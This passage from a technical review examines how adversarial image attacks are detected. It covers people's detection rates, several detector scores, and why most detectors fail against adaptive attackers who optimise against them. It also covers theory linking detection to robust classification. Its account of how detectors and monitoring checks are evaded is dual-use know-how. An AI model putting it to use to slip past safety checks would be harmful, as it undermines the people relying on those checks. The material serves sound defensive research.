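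### When altered images are rare

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything become more willing to answer "nothing there", and may stop looking sooner.

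In most tests of edited, generated or adversarial images, fakes are at least as common as targets were in the easier version of that search. The hit rates in these tests are therefore probably higher than people would achieve when only one image in a hundred or a thousand has been altered. Sensitivity may change less than the hit rate if rarity mainly affects people's threshold for calling an image fake, and not how closely they look.

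Rarity also makes each alarm less trustworthy, even if people's behaviour does not change at all. Lewis and colleagues set out the calculation for deepfakes, and it works equally well for altered images:

P(altered | called altered) = Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of images that are altered, and H and F are again the hit and false-alarm rates. In the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues, H was 60% and F was 28%. At those rates, when half the photographs are edited, 68% of the flagged ones are edited. If only 100 photographs in a collection of 10,000 were edited, the same viewers would flag 60 of them along with 2,772 originals, so only about 2% of the flagged photographs would be edited.

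If viewers became stricter and cut their false-alarm rate to 5% with the same sensitivity, they would wrongly flag 495 originals, but they would catch only about 20 of the 100 edited photographs.

The drop in hits outside the laboratory may be smaller for some tests than for others. Köbis and colleagues suggest that their participants may have expected videos to be genuine, as they would in everyday life, despite knowing that half were fake. If so, their threshold for calling a video fake was already fairly strict, and making fakes rare might change it less than in other tests.

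### Fakes made for people and noise made for machines

A forger who edits a photograph tries to remove anything that might make viewers suspicious, whereas an attacker who adds adversarial noise is trying to change a model's output and may care about viewers only enough to keep the noise faint. This difference limits what we can learn about adversarial images from research on edited and generated ones, but it does not make adversarial images consistently easier or harder to spot.

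Adversarial images should in some respects be harder to detect than edited photographs. Viewers of edited photographs can use their knowledge of the world, and Nightingale and colleagues found that people detected physically impossible changes, such as inconsistent shadows, more often than plausible ones. Faint adversarial noise doesn't change shadows, faces or buildings, so there is no impossible detail to find. But strong adversarial patterns should be easier to detect, because they can leave visible grain that a careful forger would have removed.

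Attackers can also exploit differences between the features that people and machines rely on. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that people identified generated stop signs without the word "STOP" as stop signs in only 19% of their judgements, while a detector did so 82% of the time. Unlike a deepfake, which has to preserve the features that persuade people, these signs only have to preserve those that the detector uses.

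Deepfake research is probably a better guide to disguised physical attacks, such as the stripes of sunlight and the dirty road patch. The designers of these attacks had to consider human drivers, who could take the wheel if they became suspicious. But a driver still has to judge whether something that looks ordinary could mislead a car, and experience with fake faces helps little with that.

Confidence also means something different in the two cases. A participant in a deepfake study rates how sure they are that a video is genuine or fake, but someone who correctly names the altered panda may be confident only that the image shows a panda.

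## Tests of classifiers built to flag suspicious inputs

An ordinary classifier labels every image and has no way to flag suspicious ones. Most engineers who want to flag them add a detector, which computes a suspicion score for each image and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold. The system can then withhold the label or pass the image to a person.

The classifier gives each image x a score s(x) and flags the image when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. Engineers often set τ using clean images alone. For example, if they can accept false alarms on 5% of clean images, they score a few thousand of them and set τ so that 5% are flagged. The hit rate is then the share of attacked images flagged at that threshold.

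Signal detection theory describes a person looking for altered images in the same way, with an impression in place of the score and a criterion in place of τ. Researchers usually report a detector's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

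Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, and each score rests on an assumption about how attacked images differ from clean ones.

### Low confidence

The cheapest score uses only what the classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, take the probability of the winning class and treat a low value as a warning. A classifier first gives each class c a raw score f_c(x), and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities. The highest one is

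p(x) = max_c [ exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) ]

*Igeood* (2022) writes the detection rule as flagging the image when p(x) ≤ δ, where δ is the lowest acceptable confidence. Here is an invented classifier with three classes and δ = 0.80:

| Image | Raw scores (panda, gibbon, bear) | After exp | Highest probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a panda | 4, 1, 0 | 54.6, 2.7, 1.0 | 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94 | "panda", no flag |
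| Panda in fog | 2, 1.5, 1 | 7.4, 4.5, 2.7 | 7.4 / 14.6 = 0.51 | Flag |
| Attacked panda | 1, 6, 0 | 2.7, 403.4, 1.0 | 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.99 | "gibbon", no flag |

The rule flags the foggy picture but misses the attack. The exponential function grows so fast that a lead of five points in the raw scores is enough to bring the classifier's confidence close to 100%.

The score relies on a classifier being less confident when it is wrong or when an image is unfamiliar. Without an attacker, this holds fairly well. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. The figure was 97% for handwritten digits and 87% for CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. This type 2 measure shows that the networks had metacognitive sensitivity.

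The networks were also overconfident. Average confidence in wrong answers was 80% on CIFAR-10, and a digit-reading network classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial images to a separate paper.

### Distance from normal features

An attack on a classifier changes its output probabilities directly, which is a reason to look for signs of trouble elsewhere. Inside the network, each layer describes an image as a list of numbers, called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features h(x) lie from those of normal training images:

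s(x) = min_c [ (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) ]

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

Suppose pandas average 10 on one feature, with a variance of 4, and 5 on another, with a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. An image at (14, 5) gets a score of 4² / 4 = 4. An image at (10, 7) is closer to the average in straight-line distance, but its score is 2² / 0.25 = 16, because pandas rarely differ that much on the second feature.

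The formula assumes that the features of every class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that attacked images fall outside all of them. Lee and colleagues' full version adds up weighted scores from several layers. It learns the weights from examples of attacked images, so it depends partly on which attacks the engineers had available.

### Disagreement after simplifying the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier twice, once on the image and once on a simplified copy, x_sq. The score adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

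s(x) = Σ_c | p_c(x) − p_c(x_sq) |

One way to simplify an image is to reduce the number of colour levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, colour values of 100 and 103 become the same, which removes much of a faint alteration. Another way is to smooth each pixel using its neighbours. The score is the sum of the changes in the classifier's probabilities between the original image and the simplified copy. If "gibbon" falls from 99% to 10% and "panda" rises from 1% to 90%, the score is 0.89 + 0.89 = 1.78, close to the maximum of 2.

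This approach assumes that removing fine detail from an image will change an attacker's label but not a correct one. That is plausible for faint noise, but a large sticker or a recoloured wall would probably survive squeezing, so the classifier might give the same wrong label before and after.

### A network trained to recognise attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, let a second network learn what attacks look like. They attach it to one of the classifier's inner layers, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1, p_adv, which they interpret as the probability that the image is adversarial. To train it, they make an attacked copy of every training image, freeze the classifier, and minimise

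L = −[ y · log(p_adv) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_adv) ]

where y is 1 for attacked images and 0 for clean ones. If the network gives an attacked image a p_adv of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11, but if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

These classifiers rely on future attacks leaving the same traces as the attacks used in training. Metzen and colleagues found that their detectors generalised to similar and weaker attacks.

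The output, p_adv, is a realistic probability only if half of the images in use are attacked, as in training. A p_adv of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an image is attacked, given the training mix. If only one image in 1,000 is attacked, the odds become 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

### Early results

Early tests of these detectors often produced impressive figures:

| Detector | Attacks in the test | Result |
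|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, trained on each attack in turn | Four, on CIFAR-10 | AUC of 91.6 to 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, trained only on the single-step attack | Three others, on CIFAR-10 | AUC of 78.1 to 98.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Eleven | 98% of attacked digits and 85% of attacked photographs caught, with about 5% false alarms |

The Mahalanobis figures are for ResNet, one type of network. Lee and colleagues also tested an older detector that combined classifier confidence with an estimate of how common an image's features are. On another type of network, its AUC for a multi-step attack was 96.8% when trained on that attack and 3.1% when trained on the single-step attack. An AUC that low means the detector almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

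The attackers in these tests knew nothing about the detector. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, states this condition when it reports the feature squeezing results, and Xu and colleagues themselves said that attackers who adapt needed more study.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. Many detectors that had done well against unaware attackers failed against adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner showed this for ten published methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They rebuilt the detector of Metzen and colleagues and confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks, but it did much worse against a stronger attack and failed completely against an adaptive attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found similar weaknesses in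 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) retested several of the standard scores on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes). Each attack was tailored to the detector being tested and could change colour values by up to 8/255.

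| Score | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, SVHN | AUC, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low softmax probability | 2.7% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| Energy, which uses all the raw scores | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.6% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Simple classifier trained on internal features | 3.0% | 8.3% | 37.0% |

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, none of these detectors caught more than 2.4% of the attacks. Flagging 5% of images at random would have caught more. Reversing the rule to flag images that look unusually normal would not help much, because an adaptive attacker could aim for a typical suspicion score.

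The results do not cover feature squeezing, and they cover only a version of the Mahalanobis detector that ignores how features vary together.

A person who cannot see an alteration scores about 50% when asked which of two images has been altered. These detectors scored far lower because the attacker had optimised the images against them. None of the human experiments involved an attack tailored to the viewer, so people's detection rates are comparable only with the early results.

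### What a fair test reports

Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible evaluation attacks each detector directly, includes attacks the detector did not see in training, checks that every change stays within the allowed limit, and reports how often the attacks succeed. The success rate matters because a badly run attack can make a detector look good. In their own tests, between 96.4% and nearly 100% of the attacks succeeded.

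A few other figures are needed to judge whether a detector is useful:

- the hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly at the strict thresholds that engineers would use in practice
- the effect on clean images, including any loss of accuracy
- results for several types of change, such as patches and recolouring as well as faint noise
- the false-alarm rate on harmless alterations, such as compression, ordinary filters and random noise of the same strength

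Unless a test includes harmlessly altered images, its results can't show whether a detector recognises attacks or responds to any kind of damage. The studies that asked people to pick out altered images also left out harmless alterations.

### The strongest recent detectors

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports the best headline figures. Its detector works with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It averages scores from several of CLIP's layers, and a second, simpler classifier checks each image it flags before an alarm is raised. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best rival caught 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms.

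Such a low false-alarm rate is valuable when attacks are rare. If 10 images in 100,000 were attacked, about 27% of VoteAlign's flags would be correct, compared with about 10% of the rival's. But these results are for a standard attack called PGD, which takes many small steps towards fooling the model. In their abstract, Wan and Yang give no figure for an attacker who knows about the detector, and they note that guarantees would require independent audits with attacks. On this evidence, VoteAlign belongs with the early successes until someone reports results against an adaptive attacker.

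Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, did test theirs against adaptive attackers. They apply distance scores to models that link images and text. One score is the average distance from an image to its k nearest neighbours among a batch of clean images. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the distance increases. These are the results for attacks on images from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs:

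| Model | Nearest neighbours: standard attack | Nearest neighbours: adaptive attack | LID: standard attack | LID: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 99.99% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust. That is fair for LID on a second collection, COCO, where its AUC stayed between 84% and 93% under the same kind of attack. The conclusion is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score, which was little better than guessing for ALBEF and TCL on Flickr30k. The test was also somewhat easier than it could have been, because the attacker knew what kind of score the detector used but not which clean images it would use for comparison.

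GeoDetect includes a proof that attacked images end up further from clean ones in the model's feature space. The proof assumes that clean images lie close to a surface in that space, and that attacked images lie more than three times as far from it. These assumptions may hold for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the model. But an adaptive attacker, the most important case, has a reason to stay near the surface, so the theorem gives no guarantee against one.

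Vashagh and Razavi-Far also built a detector of their own and attacked it directly. It consists of a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on attacks designed to fool them both. If the classifier's label is ŷ, the suspicion score is

A(x) = 1 − q(ŷ | x)

where q(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. For example, if the classifier's label is "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images with that label exceed it.

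The verifier's AUC was 79 to 81% on the three collections against adaptive attacks within 8/255. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 39% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, 42% on SVHN and 47% on STL-10. These scores are much better than the older ones, but the verifier still missed more than half of the attacks. Most people in Redgrave and Czajka's survey could see noise of this strength on photographs of birds, so a person might well notice some of the images that the verifier missed.

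The verifier did far worse when the attack followed a different limit. With an L2 limit of 3, it caught only 2.7% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, again less than random flagging would. Judged by AUC alone (65% and 72%), it would have seemed somewhat useful. On STL-10 it caught 62%. Image size may explain the difference. An L2 change of 3 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels moves each colour value by about 14 steps out of 255, well beyond what the verifier trained on. STL-10 pictures are 96 pixels wide in their original form, and at that size the same change moves each value by fewer than 5 steps.

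The newest detector, the verifier, succeeds almost entirely because it was trained on adaptive attacks, a method Metzen and colleagues had already proposed for detectors in 2017. Without this training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 dropped from 82% to 1%. The paper's more novel technique, making the training attacks imitate the internal activity that normal images produce, improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but slightly reduced detection, from an AUC of 83% to 79% on CIFAR-10.

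Three other papers, all from 2026, include tests against adaptive attackers: *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, *USAD* and *GraphRectify*. *GraphRectify*, also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, moves an existing detector from one network to another. *USAD* scores a whole set of images by comparing it with a clean set, so a high score makes the set suspect but doesn't show which image is responsible.

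*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for 2% false alarms and tests how well detection carries over to new datasets and attack methods. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each image to 51 measurements of texture, edges and similar properties, and also tests on unfamiliar attacks. Unfamiliar attacks are a harder test than familiar ones, but using them is not the same as testing against an attacker who is trying to avoid the detector.

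### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model accepts images and answers in ordinary language, so engineers can ask it whether a picture looks altered. In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for their human participants. The model rated one image at a time from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each rating cost less than a fifth of a US cent, while the full human study of one attack cost about £215.

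In the table, a rating counts as correct if it was positive for a real image or negative for an altered one. A rating of 0 ("unsure") always counts as wrong.

| Images | Mean rating | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% | |
| NCF (recoloured) | −1.50 | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| cAdv (recoloured) | −1.41 | 90.2% | 3.0 |
| SemAdv (recoloured) | −0.91 | 89.1% | 3.0 |
| DiffAttack (redrawn) | −1.51 | 88.7% | 2.9 |
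| ACA (redrawn) | −0.63 | 61.4% | 2.0 |
| AdvPP (redrawn) | 0.50 | 29.5% | 1.2 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages, with every real image that lacks a positive rating counted as a false alarm, so they may be slightly too low.

GPT-4o did well on four of the attacks but recognised only 29.5% of the AdvPP images as modified, whereas people on average rated these images as modified. GPT-4o called at most 4.2% of real photographs modified, so it was about seven times as likely to say this of an AdvPP image. It could tell the two apart to some extent but applied a very strict criterion for calling an image modified. Its average ratings for real and AdvPP images differed by 1.3 points, compared with 1.1 for people. An engineer could catch more AdvPP images by flagging everything rated below "definitely real", but this would also produce more false alarms.

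GPT-4o's ratings of the AdvPP images also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ratings spread evenly over all five points would give 1.4. GPT-4o was therefore giving firm ratings that were often wrong, rather than ratings close to "unsure".

These tests don't show how well GPT-4o would handle an adaptive attacker, because all the images were made to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. A vision-language model can also be a target. For example, the attack by Zhao and colleagues usually fooled GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much newer than GPT-4o.

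No one appears to have repeated the SCOOTER test with a newer model. The closest evidence is about other kinds of fake. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than young adults at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) describes a model trained to find AI edits and explain its verdicts. On every dataset, it detected edits more accurately than the specialised methods it was compared with, and it could sometimes tell an original from an edited version that could deceive the eye. These results make it likely that a current model would beat GPT-4o at spotting visible recolouring or redrawing. They are much weaker evidence that it would do better with faint noise, which leaves no implausible object or shadow to reason about.

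Of the detectors here, only a vision-language model could be asked about intent, for example whether someone had altered a road sign to mislead a car. The SCOOTER instructions were only about modification, so GPT-4o's results do not show whether it can recognise deception.

### Unusual, altered or wrong

The scores measure different things, and they correspond to different human abilities:

| Score | What a high level of suspicion indicates | Closest human ability |
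|---|---|---|
| Low softmax probability | The classifier is undecided between labels | Doubt about one's own answer |
| Distance from normal features | The image is unlike the training images | Noticing that something is odd |
| Feature squeezing | The label depends on fine detail | Checking an answer by squinting |
| Network trained on attacks | The image resembles known attacks | Manipulation detection |
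| Verifier | A second network doubts the label | Asking someone else for an opinion |
| Vision-language model | The picture looks edited | Manipulation detection |

Distance scores respond to unfamiliar images whether or not anyone has tampered with them. Lee and colleagues used a distance score to pick out ordinary photographs of house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 99%. The students in Liu and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they called harmless but strange-looking digits suspicious.

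Only the softmax score and the verifier's score depend directly on whether the classifier's label is likely to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax score as a way to detect wrong labels, but an attacker can easily manipulate it. The verifier is harder to manipulate, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested only whether it separates attacked images from clean ones. Of the clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier mislabelled 6.6% and the verifier flagged 5.6%. Flags on mislabelled images would be useful warnings rather than false alarms, but the published figures do not show how many of the flags were of this kind.

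A flag can mean that an image was altered or that the classifier has probably mislabelled it, and the choice matters in practice. A natural adversarial image is an unaltered photograph that the classifier confidently mislabels, so a perfect detector of errors would flag it and a perfect detector of alterations would not. If an attacker alters a picture of a panda but a robust classifier still labels it "panda", only the detector of alterations would flag it. Tests that compare successful attacks with mostly correctly labelled clean images cannot distinguish the two abilities, because nearly all the altered images are mislabelled and nearly all the clean ones are labelled correctly.

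## Mathematical results on whether flagging is easier than classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that if a reliable detector exists for changes of up to ε, so does a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2. This limits how much easier flagging an attacked image can be than classifying it, even though flagging does not require recovering the correct label, such as "panda", from the altered numbers.

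He compares two imaginary announcements about CIFAR-10. One team has a classifier that labels 90% of pictures correctly under any attack within 4/255. Another has a system that may also flag pictures, and it labels or flags 90% of them correctly under any attack within 8/255. The first announcement would have attracted wide attention, since the best comparable classifier at the time scored about 79%, while the second would have seemed like an ordinary detection paper. The theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

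### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem is about a classifier with a rejection option, which can flag an image instead of labelling it. The classifier succeeds on an image if it correctly labels the unaltered version and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The first requirement rules out a classifier that flags everything.

From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label. It handles an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

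1. Run the flagging system on x̂. If the system gives a label, output that label.
2. If the system flags x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has changed the original, x, by at most ε/2. Then x lies inside the search region, and the system accepts it, so there is always something to find. The search may come across a different accepted image, x′, but its label will also be correct. The distance d between images obeys the triangle inequality, so

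d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

This makes x′ an altered version of x within the full budget, so the system must either flag x′ or label it correctly. The system did not flag x′, so its label for x′ must be correct.

Suppose ε = 8/255 and one colour value in the original panda image is 100. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises it to 104, and the system flags the result. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, which include the original value and are all within 8 steps of it. If the same holds for every other colour value, the system labels any image it accepts in this region "panda".

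Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver expects 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

### Errors and the cost of searching

Real systems fail on some pictures, so let α be the share of unaltered pictures that the flagging system mislabels or flags, and let β be the share of pictures on which it does not meet the full definition of success above. The new classifier then mislabels at most a share α of unaltered pictures, and an attacker limited to changes of at most ε/2 can make it mislabel at most a share β of pictures.

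The proof considers each picture separately. The new classifier can give a wrong label only if the flagging system mislabels x̂, mislabels some x′ in the search region, or flags the whole region, including the original. In each case the flagging system has also failed on that picture. So if the flagging system succeeds on 90% of pictures at 8/255, the new classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255.

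The search is the impractical step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each, which makes about 10^2931 possible images. An optimisation method does not need to check every image, but when the flagging system is a neural network, no known optimisation method is sure to find an image the system accepts. The search is hardest when the system flags every image near the original except the original, because the search must then reconstruct the original exactly.

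Tramèr accepts that nobody could use this classifier in practice, but argues that its existence would still be surprising, because it needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarially trained networks can already label every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly under attack, yet they do much worse on new pictures. This supports his view about data but does not prove it. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which robustness does depend on computing power, and the theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for those.

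### Turning a classifier into a detector

The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 into a detector for attacks of size ε. To check an image, the detector searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the classifier labels differently, and flags the image if it finds one. An attack would escape only if the classifier gave the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the attacked one. This can't happen, because the image halfway back to the original is within that range and the classifier still labels it correctly.

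This detector succeeds on unaltered pictures only as often as the classifier withstands attacks of size ε/2. In Tramèr's figures, one robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59% against attacks of size 10/255 and 44% at 13/255, so it would score at most 44% at 20/255. Adding the search would raise the success rate at 20/255 to at least 59%, but the system would also flag or mislabel up to 41% of unaltered pictures. Tramèr concludes that a rejection option does not help much. The 15-point gain is useful, but few users would accept that many failures on unaltered pictures.

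### A check on published detectors

Reviewers can use the theorem to judge whether a detection result is plausible by comparing it with the best robust classifier at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report a success rate as he defines it, he calculated a minimum by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary error rate from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), this gives 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The table compares that detector with three others, including one by Roth and colleagues (2019) whose result raises no suspicion.

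| Detector | Pictures | Budget | Implied success rate | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2 of 1 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 4 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

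The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks.

Most of the original tests used fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats the results as if they covered every attack within the budget. Lee and colleagues' figures may therefore be accurate for the attacks they ran, even though the check shows that such figures are very unlikely to hold for all attacks.

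Raghuram and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, but one of their results cannot be taken at face value. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes of up to 8.9 in L2 distance, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Under that limit, an attacker can often replace a 4 with a real 9, and a system that accepts real 9s has no basis for flagging it.

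The same calculation works for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its miss rate of 61%, false-alarm rate of 5.6% and ordinary error rate of 6.6% imply a success rate of at least 27%. This figure is believable but unimpressive, because a classifier that never flags anything also counts as a flagging system, and the best robust classifiers now label about 75% of attacked pictures correctly at the same budget.

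For a few defences, researchers can prove a minimum robust accuracy instead of estimating it with attacks. At the time, the best proven accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector had a proven 37% at 8/255. With both perturbation sizes doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These pairs are about as close as the theorem would suggest, though Tramèr cautions that his argument carries less weight here because extra computing can help to prove robustness.

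### Patches and other changes without a distance

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, which does not hold for every way of measuring a change. Suppose an attacker may cover one small square of a photograph, and puts a patch in the top left corner. The search could then change a square in the bottom right corner. The resulting image differs from the original in two places, so the flagging system's guarantee, which covers only one-patch attacks, doesn't apply to it. Tramèr notes that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to patches measured in this way. It also doesn't apply to recoloured or regenerated photographs if the attacker has no distance limit. Detection might be easier than classification for these attacks, but this has been neither proved nor disproved.

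### Abstaining after seeing the whole batch

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker submit any images, with no limit on changes. But the classifier may abstain, and it receives the whole batch of test images, without labels, before it chooses which ones to label.

The algorithm needs both the right to abstain and access to the whole batch of images. If it couldn't abstain, it would have to label images unlike anything in its training data. Without the batch, it couldn't defend against an attacker who finds one image it gets wrong and submits it thousands of times. Each copy may look normal, but a dense cluster of near-identical images is suspicious.

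In the strictest version of the model, the learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the learner's algorithm, takes n ordinary test images and replaces as many as they like. An algorithm called Rejectron then decides where h should abstain:

1. Look for a second classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test images still accepted.
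2. If there is one, reject every image on which the two disagree, and repeat.
3. If there is none, stop, and let h label the remaining images.

The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the candidates for the second classifier. If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the test images, the true rule would disagree with it on those images, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects ordinary test images, which come from the same source.

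With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test images that h mislabels and the share of the ordinary images that Rejectron would reject are at most

ε* = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "yes between a and b, no elsewhere" on a line, d is 2. With 10,000 training examples, as many test examples and δ = 1%, ε* is about 7.6%. With a million of each, it is about 0.9%.

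Neural networks are far more flexible, and if d were a million, the learner would need nearly seven billion labelled examples, and as many test images, to bring ε* down to 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of rules, no algorithm can make errors and rejections both shrink faster than √(d/n). If even the best candidate rule mislabels 2% of images, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both errors and false rejections below 5%.

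They also ran a small experiment on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, their attacker took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. A simplified version of the method, which learned to tell the test batch from the training data, rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the letters it accepted. An existing abstaining classifier, which judged each image separately, accepted the copies and misclassified them.

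These results are compatible with Tramèr's theorem because the two guarantees differ. Tramèr's flagging system judges one image at a time and must withstand every allowed change to it. Rejectron limits the share of errors in a batch, so with ε* at 7.6%, several hundred attacked images in a batch of 10,000 could still get through. That may be acceptable to a website that reviews its uploads once a day, which is close to one of the uses Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. A car approaching a stop sign cannot wait to collect a batch, and one error may cause an accident.

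Two later theoretical papers, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) and Montasser's *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026), consider abstention when inputs arrive one after another.

### Detecting an attack or repairing its effect

A defender might also respond to a suspicious image by computing a new answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare this with detection. In detection, as they define it, the defender publishes a model f, the attacker sends an input, and the defender must flag the input if f gets it wrong. In mitigation, the defender may compute a new answer after seeing the input, and must flag the input if the new answer is wrong.

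For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it outputs f's label along with its own flag. A mitigator can be turned into a detector that flags an input if the mitigator flags it or gives it a different label from f's. When f is wrong and the mitigator's label is right, the two labels must differ, because a classification task has only one right answer. Ordinary images cause few false alarms, since both labels are usually right. If each is wrong 2% of the time, they disagree on at most 4% of images.

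Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one needs no long search and no limit on the attacker's changes. But it proves less, because a mitigator is allowed to flag. A defence that flags every attacked panda image and never recovers the label "panda" counts as successful mitigation, so the result doesn't show that detecting attacks is as hard as labelling attacked images correctly.

The equivalence fails when a question has many right answers, as in text generation. Two right answers may differ, so disagreement no longer shows that one is wrong. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Questions vary in difficulty, and a correct answer to one can serve as a harder question. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, then encrypts the question it failed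 on so that no detector can determine its difficulty. The defender can still answer correctly by collecting a modest amount of new data. The task is artificial, and the result has little bearing on labelling photographs.

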